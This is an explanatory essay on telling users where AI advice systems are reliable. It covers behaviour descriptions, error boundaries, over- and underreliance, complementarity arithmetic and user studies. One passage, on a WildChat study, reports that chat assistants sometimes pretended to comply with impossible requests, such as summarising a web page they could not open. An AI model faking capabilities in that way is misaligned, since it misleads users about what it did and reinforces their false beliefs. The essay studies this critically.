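# Telling Users What an AI System Does Well and Badly

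## What users are told and why

AI systems that give advice are rarely equally reliable on every kind of case. A *behaviour description* is a statement for users of how well a system performs on one named category of case. Suppose a program that sorts hotel reviews into genuine and fake is right on 90% of reviews overall, and comes with the description "20% accurate on reviews with more than three exclamation marks". A user who knows only the overall figure has good reason to accept nearly every verdict. A user who has also read the description will do better to reverse the program's verdict on those reviews, since only two verdicts are possible and the opposite one is right 80% of the time.

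The term "behavior description" comes from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who tested such descriptions in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* on people sorting hotel reviews, satellite photographs and pictures of birds. They define it broadly, as any detail of how a system performs on a subgroup of cases. The detail may be a rate (an email filter wrongly flags marketing messages as spam 53% of the time) or a habit (a captioning program often describes mountain climbing as skiing). They say it should also be actionable, meaning that the user learns both whether to override the system and what answer to give instead. A user who rejects the system's answer on whether a review is genuine or fake has only one other option, but a user choosing among ten bird species still has nine, and an accuracy figure doesn't help narrow them down. A more useful description would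 name the two similar woodpeckers that the program confuses.

Users of language models have the same need across many more subjects. A review classifier has one task, so a regular user has some chance of noticing where it is weak. A chatbot answers questions about tax, chemistry and a failing marriage in the same fluent prose. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that this generality can foster an "illusion of universal competence" that hides the domains where the model is weak.

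### The basic terms

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) sets out the central definitions using a hospital example. A doctor must decide whether to place a patient in a special, costly outpatient programme. A classifier (a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes) recommends yes or no, and the doctor accepts or overrides it.

The *error boundary* is a function *f* that takes a patient's data *x* and the classifier's recommendation *h(x)*, and returns "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" if it is not. The classifier might, for example, be wrong about older patients with high blood pressure and right about everyone else. The error boundary is different from the classifier's decision boundary, which separates the patients it would send to the programme from those it would not.

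The doctor's *mental model* is a second function, *m*, which maps what she can see of the patient, *x′*, to a decision about whether to trust the recommendation. A doctor who has watched the classifier fail on two older patients may form too broad a mental model and conclude that it fails on older patients in general. What the doctor sees can also differ from *x*. Bansal and colleagues point out that she may know that a patient does not take his medication, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may have the latest test results and trends. If the errors follow a feature that the doctor cannot see, two patients who look alike to her will get one good recommendation and one bad one, and describing the errors in terms of that feature will not help her.

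Where *m* and *f* disagree, the doctor can make two mistakes. *Overreliance* is following the AI where it is wrong, as when she leaves a patient out of the programme because the classifier underrated his risk. *Underreliance* is rejecting the AI where it is right, as when she overrides a sound recommendation for an older patient with normal blood pressure because she thinks the classifier fails on older patients. Ibrahim and colleagues give an example of overreliance on a language model, in which a programmer accepts generated code with a security hole even though she has the expertise to act differently. They add that a language model's output, unlike the hospital classifier's, can be partly correct, so it may be wrong either to accept or to reject all of it.

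Both terms refer to what people do. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish them from trust, which is an attitude, because someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. They also distinguish appropriate reliance from mere compliance. A user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. Researchers do not all use these terms in the same way. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) use "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where a person who was wrong adopts the AI's right answer, which most readers would call good use of advice.

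*Joint accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct when a person decides with the AI's advice. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues on detecting fake hotel reviews, joint accuracy was 74.6%, well above the 51.1% for people alone but below the 87.0% for the AI alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tabulate this result with others from earlier work on AI explanations and find that joint accuracy was lower than the AI's own accuracy in every case.

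What those experiments lacked is *complementarity*: joint accuracy higher than that of the human alone and of the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues, who also call it synergy, write it as two inequalities. With *X* for the truth, *H* for the human's own judgement, *A* for the AI's and *F* for the final decision,

Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*H* = *X*) and Pr(*F* = *X*) > Pr(*A* = *X*).

The hotel-review figures satisfy the first condition but not the second. Both conditions are met if a doctor and a classifier are each right on 80% of patients when working alone, and the doctor is right on 85% with the classifier's advice. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property of an interaction, relative to a given task and set of data. Nobody can therefore certify a system as complementary in general, because a change of users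 or cases can reverse the answer.

### Confidence scores, explanations and behaviour descriptions

Designers have tried several ways to help users tell good advice from bad, and these are easily confused. Suppose the review program labels a review with four exclamation marks as genuine. It could show a confidence score of 85%. It could highlight the words that most influenced its verdict, such as "wonderful" and "anniversary". Or it could show that it has labeled 20% of such reviews correctly.

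A *confidence score* is the system's estimate that a particular answer is correct. It lets the user rank answers and focus on the doubtful ones. Its usefulness depends on whether high scores go with right answers, a property that psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which shares only its main title with the work of Bansal and colleagues, isolated this property by giving people advice from several AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong. It measured this separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Higher AUC made complementarity more likely, and each additional 0.1 was associated with a gain of about two percentage points in joint accuracy over the better of human and AI. But a confidence score applies to a single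 answer and doesn't show the user a pattern she can use in the next case. A program could report 85% confidence on each of a hundred exclamatory reviews and be right on only twenty, and a user who saw only the scores would have to keep her own tally to find out. For language models, researchers also still find it hard to compute the uncertainty reliably, as Ibrahim and colleagues note.

An *explanation* gives the grounds for a particular answer, or an approximation of them. A user may see from it that the program relied on something irrelevant, but she does not learn how often answers reached on such grounds are wrong, and a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested explanations with 1,626 participants on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from the American law-school admission test, choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the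 people. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and written justifications for the test questions. In every condition with AI help, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but explanations added no significant improvement over confidence alone. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Participants seem to have treated the explanations more as arguments for the answer than as material for checking it.

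A *behaviour description* states what a system tends to output for a kind of case, which Cabrera and colleagues contrast with an explanation of why it produced a given output. The description gives the user an error rate and a way to recognise the cases it applies to, and she can remember both. She cannot tell from it whether the review in front of her is among the 20% that the program gets right. Somebody must also have thought of the category and measured the system on it, so a case without a description may be safe or may just be unexamined. Users may overlook that distinction. In the experiments of Cabrera and colleagues, people shown descriptions for some cases tended to rely more on the AI for the rest, which helped them there because the AI was 95% accurate on those other cases.

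A designer can show all of these together, and Cabrera and colleagues recommend behaviour descriptions as a supplement to the other aids. Conflicts between the aids are also informative. When the system reports high confidence on a case from a category where it has a poor record, the conflict warns users that the confidence score means little for that category.

### Trust in automation

Before machine-learning systems gave advice, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, were already asking whether operators' trust in an automatic system tracks its reliability as circumstances change. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in automation*. One of their opening cases is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In another, pilots trusted the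 autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. By contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and undermined their potential benefits. Lee and See refer to overreliance as misuse and underreliance as disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley had introduced in 1997.

They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and judge how well trust fits the machine in three respects. *Calibration* is how closely the level of trust matches the machine's capability. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability; it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine (functional specificity) or to a particular moment or situation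 (temporal specificity).

A user who expects the review program to be right nine times in ten is well calibrated on average. But if she expects this of every review, whatever it looks like, her trust has low specificity. If exclamation marks lower her trust only a little while accuracy falls from 95% to 20%, her trust has poor resolution. An overall accuracy figure can give her the right average expectation, but she cannot learn from it on which reviews to doubt the program, or how much.

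Lee and See had some evidence that people can manage the finer adjustments. In experiments on process control, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. A small fault with unpredictable results harmed trust more than a large but constant error. People also kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. Training air traffic controllers on how the reliability of their decision aids varied with the situation made their trust more appropriate. All this evidence comes from trained operators or laboratory participants who had a modest number of controls and modes to keep track of. It does not settle how well an untrained person will do with a classifier whose errors follow some combination of features.

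The review also sorts the information that trust can rest on into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation does and has done, *process* is how it operates, and *purpose* is why its designers built it. Behaviour descriptions are performance information, and explanations are process information. Lee and See recommended both. Their advice to designers includes "Show how past performance depends on situations", which nearly defines a behaviour description two decades before the term existed. They wanted designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and noted that little research had yet addressed how to promote it when a machine's capability varies with its surroundings.

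Research on AI advice began addressing the question in about 2019, when Bansal and colleagues, citing Lee and See, used a simple game to study how people learn a classifier's error boundary. While an operator decides when to engage or disengage an automatic controller, a classifier's user decides whether to accept or override each recommendation, and experimenters can score each decision as right or wrong. Few studies have done this so far. Raees and Papangelis searched for work from 2018 onwards and found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, most of them from 2023 to 2025.

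### Why not fix the failures?

Cabrera and colleagues give several reasons why a developer who knows that a program fails on exclamatory reviews may need to warn users instead of simply repairing it. A neural network has no faulty line of code to correct, and a change that removes one failure can produce others. They cite interviews by Holstein and colleagues with machine-learning practitioners, who would often try to fix one problem and see the model start failing in unrelated ways, and a study by Hopkins and Booth in which practitioners avoided or limited updates for fear of this. Repair may also take a large amount of new training data, which is expensive and may be hard to get, such as photographs from all parts of the world or recordings of many accents. Meanwhile, people have to work with the system as it is. Lee and See had made much the same point about automation in general, which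 cannot be completely reliable because of design errors, maintenance problems and unforeseen conditions.

These replies do not cover every case. If a two-way classifier really is 20% accurate on a category that software can recognise, for example by counting exclamation marks, the developer can reverse its output for that category and does not need to tell users. The argument for telling users is stronger when accuracy is near 50%, as with the email filter's 53%, because reversing the output then gains little or nothing. It is stronger still when the user has information that the program lacks, as the doctor does about the patient who does not take his medication.

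Users build their mental models on the old version of a system, so an update can violate their expectations even as it improves the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) covers how to update a system so that it stays compatible with those expectations. To help users adjust, Cabrera and colleagues suggest that developers rerun their error analysis on the new version and release revised behaviour descriptions with it.

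## When knowing the weak spots can raise joint accuracy

Warning users that an AI system is weak on some types of case improves their decisions only if they have a better option in those cases than following the system. How much better that option is, and how many cases it applies to, limit what any behaviour description can achieve.

### The ceiling

Divide the cases into categories. Category *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of all cases. The AI is right on a fraction *aᵢ* of that category, and the user, working alone, on a fraction *hᵢ*. The AI's overall accuracy is then the sum of *wᵢaᵢ*, and the user's is the sum of *wᵢhᵢ*. A user who knew all these figures would follow the AI wherever *aᵢ* is larger and her own judgement wherever *hᵢ* is larger. Her joint accuracy would be

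Σ *wᵢ* × max(*aᵢ*, *hᵢ*).

This sum is never lower than either party's accuracy. It is higher than both only if the AI is better in at least one category and the user is better in at least one other. If the AI is at least as good as the user in every category, the maximum is always *aᵢ* and the sum equals the AI's accuracy. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) proves the same result for losses instead of accuracies.

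This illustration borrows its mix of cases from the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, but the calculation is not one of their results. Of 30 cases, the AI is 95% accurate on 20, 40% accurate on five and 20% accurate on the other five. A user who always follows the AI can expect 19 + 2 + 1 = 22 right answers, or 73.3%.

If she instead follows the AI on the 20 strong cases and uses her own judgement on the ten weak ones, and is right a fraction *h* of the time in every category, their joint accuracy is (19 + 10*h*)/30. At *h* = 0.56, about what unaided people managed on the hotel reviews, that is 24.6 right answers, or 82%. This is 8.7 points better than the AI alone, because she knows where the AI is weak and doesn't follow it there. At *h* = 0.9, roughly the unaided level on the satellite photographs, it is 28 right answers, or 93.3%. She is now more accurate than the AI and would have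 scored 90% without it, so the gain over the better of the two is only 3.3 points. All of that gain comes from knowing where the AI is strong and following it on those 20 cases, where its accuracy is 95%.

When there are only two possible answers, a user who reverses the AI's answer on the weak cases gets 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 right, or 86.7%, regardless of ability. This is better than relying on the 56% user's judgement but worse than relying on the 90% user's.

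The ceiling depends on how finely the categories are drawn. A category on which the AI is 40% accurate might consist of one half at 80% and another at 0%, and a user who could tell the halves apart would follow the AI on the first. At the extreme, she would pick the right party in each case whenever either was right. If her errors and the AI's were independent within each category, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the thirty cases at *h* = 0.56. A user who knew only the three accuracy figures could not get from 82% to 88%, because she would also need some sign in the case itself of which party was right.

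Reaching the ceiling also requires her to rely on the AI unevenly. Let *rᵢ* be the share of category *i* on which she uses her own judgement. If her choice of cases within a category is unrelated to who is right, her gain over the AI alone is

Σ *wᵢ* × *rᵢ* × (*hᵢ* − *aᵢ*).

When *rᵢ* is the same in every category, joint accuracy is a weighted average of the user's and the AI's accuracies, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. For example, if a user who is 56% accurate has heard only that the AI is imperfect and overrides it on a random quarter of cases, joint accuracy is 69%.

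Relying more on whichever party is better at each type of case may still not be enough to beat the algorithm alone. In a made-up medical example from Donahue and colleagues, doctors grade the severity of a disease with an average error of 0.75 grades, against 0.5 for an algorithm. There are two equally common types of patient record. Doctors are off by 1 grade on the first type and 0.5 on the second, and the algorithm is off by 0.35 and 0.65. Always choosing the better party would reduce the average error to 0.425. If doctors give their own view a weight of 0.25 on the first type and 0.75 on the second, the error is 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. If they instead give it 0.9 on the first type and 0.1 on the second, the error rises to 0.79, worse than either party alone.

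Donahue and colleagues show that a user and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone even when both do worse on the same category, as they might on blurred images, provided the gap between their accuracy differs enough from one category to the next.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI system and human raters separately check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. The AI was right on 87.7% and the raters' majority vote on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the raters scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' verdict for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The formula gives the same result, since 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total and 14.6% of the raters' 10.8-point advantage is 1.6 points. The gain may be slightly overstated,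 because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off from among those that worked best on the same sentences. Software sorted the sentences by confidence score, not by a category described in words, so nobody had to recognise a weak case.

### The cost of misrecognition

A person working from a behaviour description has to do that sorting herself, and she will make mistakes in both directions. In the example of thirty cases with *h* = 0.56 throughout, suppose she spots 80% of the weak cases but also distrusts 20% of the strong ones, and uses her own judgement whenever she distrusts the AI.

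- Of the 20 strong cases she follows the AI on 16 and gets 16 × 0.95 = 15.2 right. On the other four she gets 4 × 0.56 = 2.24.
- Of the ten weak cases she judges eight herself and gets 8 × 0.56 = 4.48 right. On the two she misses she follows an AI that averages 30%, which adds 0.6.

The total is 22.52 right answers, or 75.1%. That is 1.7 points more than she would get by always following the AI, while perfect recognition would have gained her 8.7 points.

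Most of the loss comes from false alarms. Each weak case she catches gains her 0.56 − 0.30 = 0.26 right answers on average, while each strong case she wrongly distrusts loses her 0.95 − 0.56 = 0.39. She needs three catches to offset two false alarms, and strong cases are twice as common as weak ones. A description vague enough to make her doubt neighbouring cases could easily leave her less accurate than no description.

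For the expert at *h* = 0.9, by contrast, a false alarm lowers her chance of being right by only 0.05, while a missed weak case lowers it by 0.6. With the same recognition rates she scores 88.7%, below the 90% she would have reached by ignoring the AI. Reversing the AI's answer is riskier still, because doing so on a strong case cuts her chance of being right from 95% to 5%.

| Strategy on the thirty cases (illustration) | User at 56% | User at 90% |
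|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Always use own judgement | 56.0% | 90.0% |
| Own judgement on weak cases, perfect recognition | 82.0% | 93.3% |
| Own judgement, spotting 80% of weak cases and distrusting 20% of strong ones | 75.1% | 88.7% |
| Reverse the AI on weak cases, perfect recognition (two answers only) | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Reverse the AI, with the same recognition errors (two answers only) | 72.0% | 72.0% |

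These averages also don't show who bears the errors. With imperfect recognition, the expert's accuracy on the weak cases falls from 90% without the AI to 78% with it. If those cases are a particular group of patients, that group is worse off while other patients benefit. Donahue and colleagues prove a more general result. In their model, a system with complementarity cannot improve on the human alone in every category. In categories where the human performs better than the AI, adding the AI can at best do no harm.

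Campagner and colleagues express the recognition requirement as a condition on overrides. Suppose there are two possible answers, the AI is more accurate overall, and the final decision never departs from an answer both parties agree on. Compared with following the AI, each override then adds one right decision if the AI was wrong and removes one if it was right. Complementarity therefore occurs exactly when more than half of the overrides correct an AI error.

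They checked this and related conditions against seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the advice of a real or simulated AI, and then decided. In only three studies was joint accuracy higher than both the clinicians' and the AI's alone. When radiologists reading knee scans disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their joint accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. Endoscopists judging colorectal lesions were right in 954 such cases and wrong in 251. Their joint accuracy was 80%, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the AI alone.

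Campagner and colleagues attribute the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less ready to correct it. Their own counts fit this explanation poorly, because in the four studies without complementarity, clinicians who were right at first still kept their answer against a wrong AI 85% to 91% of the time. But clinicians who were wrong at first also kept their answer against a correct AI 59% to 84% of the time. The radiologists kept their answer in 91% of the disagreements where they were right and 84% of those where they were wrong, which is close to the uniform reliance that cannot produce a gain. The endoscopists changed their answer more often but much more selectively, keeping it in 64% of the disagreements where they were right and 23% of those where they were wrong.

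### The record across experiments

The usual historical baseline is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. People with AI help did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

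That average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone when the human was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Part of the difference may simply be because humans made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. If they tended to keep their own answers, that would reduce accuracy much more when the AI was better than when they were. This would explain the losses but not the gains, which require some skill in choosing between the human's answer and the AI's.

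Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Attempts to make reliance more selective have also had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and classed the intervention's effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and not explicit in six.

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI alone in *AutoAnalysis*. They report 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and find much the same pattern: on average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that measured the AI alone, and leaving out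 eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. AI agents also found and screened the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples of this work. Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work between them, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in future experiments, since those studies may differ from the rest in other ways.

Neither synthesis separately estimates how well users did when they knew which categories the AI handled badly. Both describe how people perform with AI advice in general, and results varied so widely between experiments that the averages predict little about any particular system.

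### When the AI improves

Suppose developers raise the AI's accuracy on the two weak categories from 40% and 20% to 70% and 60%, and leave the strong cases at 95%. The AI alone now scores 85%. The user with 56% accuracy no longer beats it in any category, so she can't do better than the AI alone. If she still distrusts it on the old weak cases, she stays at 82%. The description now lowers her accuracy by three points, whereas before the update it raised it by almost nine.

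The expert can still reach at most 93.3%, because she is still better than the AI on the weak cases. But following the AI on a weak case she failed to notice now lowers her chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points, down from 60. If she recognizes weak cases only as well as before, she scores 91%, just above the 90% she scores alone. An improving AI can thus make complementarity easier for a while. Once it passes 90% on both weak categories, the expert can no longer raise accuracy by choosing between its answer and hers.

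A user deciding whether to follow an AI needs to compare its accuracy with her own, and a low accuracy figure can mislead her about which is better. Suppose a bird-identification program is right on 40% of wrens, and a novice choosing among ten species can only guess. She will be right 10% of the time, so she should follow the program even though it is usually wrong. A warning about its accuracy on wrens would help her only if she could pass the picture to someone who knows wrens, or leave it unlabelled. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore look for groups of cases where human and AI performance differ, rather than simply for AI errors, though teaching people the resulting rules had no effect on a test of multiple-choice questions.

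*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens if the AI keeps improving but people's use of it does not. A person and an AI each estimate some quantity from evidence that partly overlaps. The person treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own, so she counts the shared evidence twice. A physician makes the same mistake when she adds a test result to a recommendation that already reflects it. Because of this double counting, a sufficiently precise AI is more accurate alone than the person is with its help.

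The greater the overlap, the sooner that happens. If her background knowledge is as precise as her evidence about the case, the formulas of Amin and colleagues put the crossover at an AI about 2.6 times as precise as her own evidence when she already has a quarter of the AI's information, and 1.4 times when she has half. When she has three quarters or more, the combination doesn't beat both parties at any level of AI precision. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would always gain from the advice, so the crossover depends on how people use the AI as well as how good it is. The model also treats all cases alike. A real system can be far past the crossover in most categories but short of it in a few, where the user's own judgement is still valuable.

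## What users believe about a system's limits without being told

A user without a behaviour description has to infer the error boundary from the answers she has seen the system get right and wrong. How well she does this depends on the pattern of the errors, whether she later learns who was right, and the assumptions she starts with.

### Learning from feedback

Bansal and colleagues isolated this kind of learning with a game in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). A worker on a simulated assembly line decides whether each object is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer, and the worker either accepts it or presses a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if Marvin is wrong. Computing earns nothing. The researchers generated the right answers at random, so nobody could get better at spotting defects, and the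 only way to earn money was to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

With these payoffs, accepting is worthwhile only where Marvin is right more than 80% of the time. In a related experiment, Marvin started at exactly 80% accuracy, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average, the same as one who computed everything. A worker who knew the error boundary would average 3.2 cents per object.

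Bansal and colleagues trace one worker round by round. Marvin, the AI, was wrong on every small circle and nothing else. The worker accepted a wrong answer on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those. She then lost money on small blue circles, learned to override those as well, and later made another mistake on a small red one. Most of her mistakes came before round 45. Eventually she realised that colour was irrelevant and made no more mistakes. Her early mental model was over-fitted, meaning it covered only some of the cases where Marvin erred. A worker who distrusted all small shapes would have an over-generalised one.

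The researchers then varied the boundary, hiring 25 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform for each version. Workers scored lower when Marvin erred on two separate types of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it erred on one. They also scored lower when the objects had more visible features, since more features allow more possible patterns. It is less clear whether a single type is easier to learn when it is defined more narrowly. For a fixed number of visible features, scores rose as the type became narrower, which Bansal and colleagues attributed to the errors being more specific. Yet *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, by the same group, reports that boundaries combining fewer features are easier to learn. The evidence against having several separate weak spots is therefore stronger than the evidence against having one that takes several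 words to describe.

The strictness of the boundary also mattered. Bansal and colleagues call a boundary stochastic when it separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. They tested four degrees of stochasticity, and the average payoffs below follow from their error rates.

| Marvin's error rate on the weak type | Error rate on other objects | Average payoff for accepting: weak type | Average payoff for accepting: other objects | Workers' decisions over time |
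|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents | Improved |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents | Improved |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents | Improved, but with more distrust of right answers |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent | Stayed near 50% correct |

Workers learned as long as Marvin was perfect outside the weak type, though more slowly as the errors became less regular. When Marvin also made errors elsewhere, workers barely improved. The payoffs may be part of the reason. Even a worker who knew the last boundary exactly would gain only a cent on average by accepting Marvin's answers outside it, so she lost little by computing the answer herself every time. Still, the last row most resembles real systems. The AI in Cabrera and colleagues' experiments, for instance, also erred occasionally outside its weak categories.

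The game was in other ways an easy place to learn. Workers saw the result of every decision immediately, whereas a doctor may wait a month to learn whether a patient was readmitted, and a person who asks a chatbot about tax may never learn whether the answer was right. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, which probably removed some honest slow learners too. They recommend that developers choosing between two equally accurate models prefer the one with simpler, more regular errors. A tool that recorded errors as they happened might help users cope with a more complex boundary. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), presented to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that little earlier work had compared different patterns of AI error.

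### Generalising from one answer to another

Marvin's objects had a handful of features, and a worker could see many examples of each type. A language model covers too many subjects for anyone to sample them so thoroughly. A user sees the model answer a few questions and guesses how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalisation function. It takes a question the user has seen answered, together with the answer, and returns her belief about the chance that the model will answer a different question correctly.

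They measured it with a survey in which people estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change in people's beliefs. Most people, for instance, don't treat a correct answer about a television sitcom as evidence of whether the model can add. To get enough cases where beliefs changed, Vafa and colleagues trained a program to pick pairs that looked likely to change them. The same type of program could predict from the text of two new questions whether people would change their minds, with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right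 had an AUC of 0.60. People's generalisations are therefore fairly predictable, even though they are often wrong.

People were more likely to revise a belief after a wrong answer (a 46% chance, by the program's estimate) than after a right one (32%). When a model answers an easy question about colour correctly, people learn little about how well it knows chemistry, but if it gets the colour wrong, they tend to doubt its chemistry too. That inference is sound for a human student. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who likewise found that people project human notions of difficulty onto language models where they do not apply. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people more generally give undue weight to striking experiences when they update their beliefs.

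Vafa and colleagues collected failures from Llama-2 70B, a model Meta released in 2023, that show how such inferences go wrong. After the model calculated an economic quantity correctly, people raised their estimate of its arithmetic, but it then got a simple arithmetic problem wrong. It also correctly tracked which position one footballer ended up in after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical puzzle about her teammate.

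Misjudgements like these can make a better model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first will give it only arithmetic and get right answers every time. If she concludes that the second is good at mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

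To see whether real models had this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared the performance of eight models with the beliefs people were predicted to hold about them. They scored each match for users with different tolerances for error. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best for users who hand over a question whenever they think success is more likely than not, and worst for users who demand 99% certainty. They conclude that larger models can induce false confidence.

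The evidence for that conclusion is slight. At the 99% setting, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to the average chance of failure that people assigned to questions the model got wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379, and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. That difference of about one percentage point comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the program estimated the beliefs. It is more telling that, for all eight models, people who had seen a single answer gave the model a roughly 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it was about to get wrong.

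Regular users see hundreds of answers, but this experience does not always correct their beliefs about what a system does well. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) compares people's beliefs about themselves, other people and AI agents. People overestimated the agents relative to themselves and expected an agent's different abilities to be closely related, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. Their mental models were particularly poor at capturing an agent's separate strengths and weaknesses, which they would need to know to judge when to follow it. This may also help explain why most single answers in Vafa and colleagues' survey had no effect, since someone who starts from an overall impression of ability has little reason to revise it for one subject.

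### Misconceptions that the system does not correct

Users can be wrong about what a system can do at all. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such mistakes in WildChat, a public archive of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The service only exchanged text, and could not open web pages, run code, read files or remember earlier conversations. A user who pasted in a web address and asked for a program based on the page was therefore wrongly assuming that the assistant could open it.

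A language model screened 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python and flagged 754, which the researchers then annotated by hand. In 450 conversations, about 4% of those screened, they found at least one of eight assumptions about what the system could do. For example, users assumed that it could access the web, run code, produce images or other non-text output, or remember past sessions.

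The 4% does not measure how many users were mistaken. People sometimes ask for the impossible just to see what happens, which would make the figure too high. But O'Brien and colleagues kept only misconceptions that leave plain traces in a conversation, which makes it too low. In an earlier attempt with a longer list, annotators agreed only moderately. For example, they could not settle whether someone who asks if a program "works" believes the assistant can run it. A user who thinks the assistant is reliable on one programming library and weak on another may never write anything that reveals this belief.

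The assistant's replies did little to correct users' misconceptions. It sometimes refused outright, sometimes answered with qualifications, and sometimes pretended to comply. Explicit refusals appeared in only a minority of the 450 conversations. Among the most frequent misconceptions, they were rarest where compliance was easiest to fake. A user who asks for a summary of a web page and receives a plausible one will think she has seen the assistant read the web, and she will make her next request with more confidence in that false belief. Marvin's workers lost 16 cents when they trusted it wrongly and learned from the loss, but this user may mistake the error for a success.

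O'Brien and colleagues conclude that tools need to show users their capabilities outside the conversation. The specific misconceptions are dated, since many chatbots can now search the web and run code, but similar-looking interfaces still differ in which of these functions they offer.

Users also form beliefs about a system's accuracy. In the interviews behind *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), ChatGPT users said that it often went wrong on highly specific or technical topics. One found it better on factual and logical questions than on subjective ones, and another said it failed at programming tasks that required some creativity. Most thought they could generally recognise a wrong answer, especially on subjects they knew. This leaves them most exposed to errors on unfamiliar subjects. On such subjects, one participant looked for odd phrasing, which is a poor guide because, as Ibrahim and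 colleagues point out, language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones.

### Whether current models fail where people expect

Researchers often describe AI capabilities as a "jagged frontier", meaning that systems fail at some things people find easy and succeed at others people find hard. If users judge difficulty by human standards, such a system should surprise them and perhaps discourage them from using it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions.

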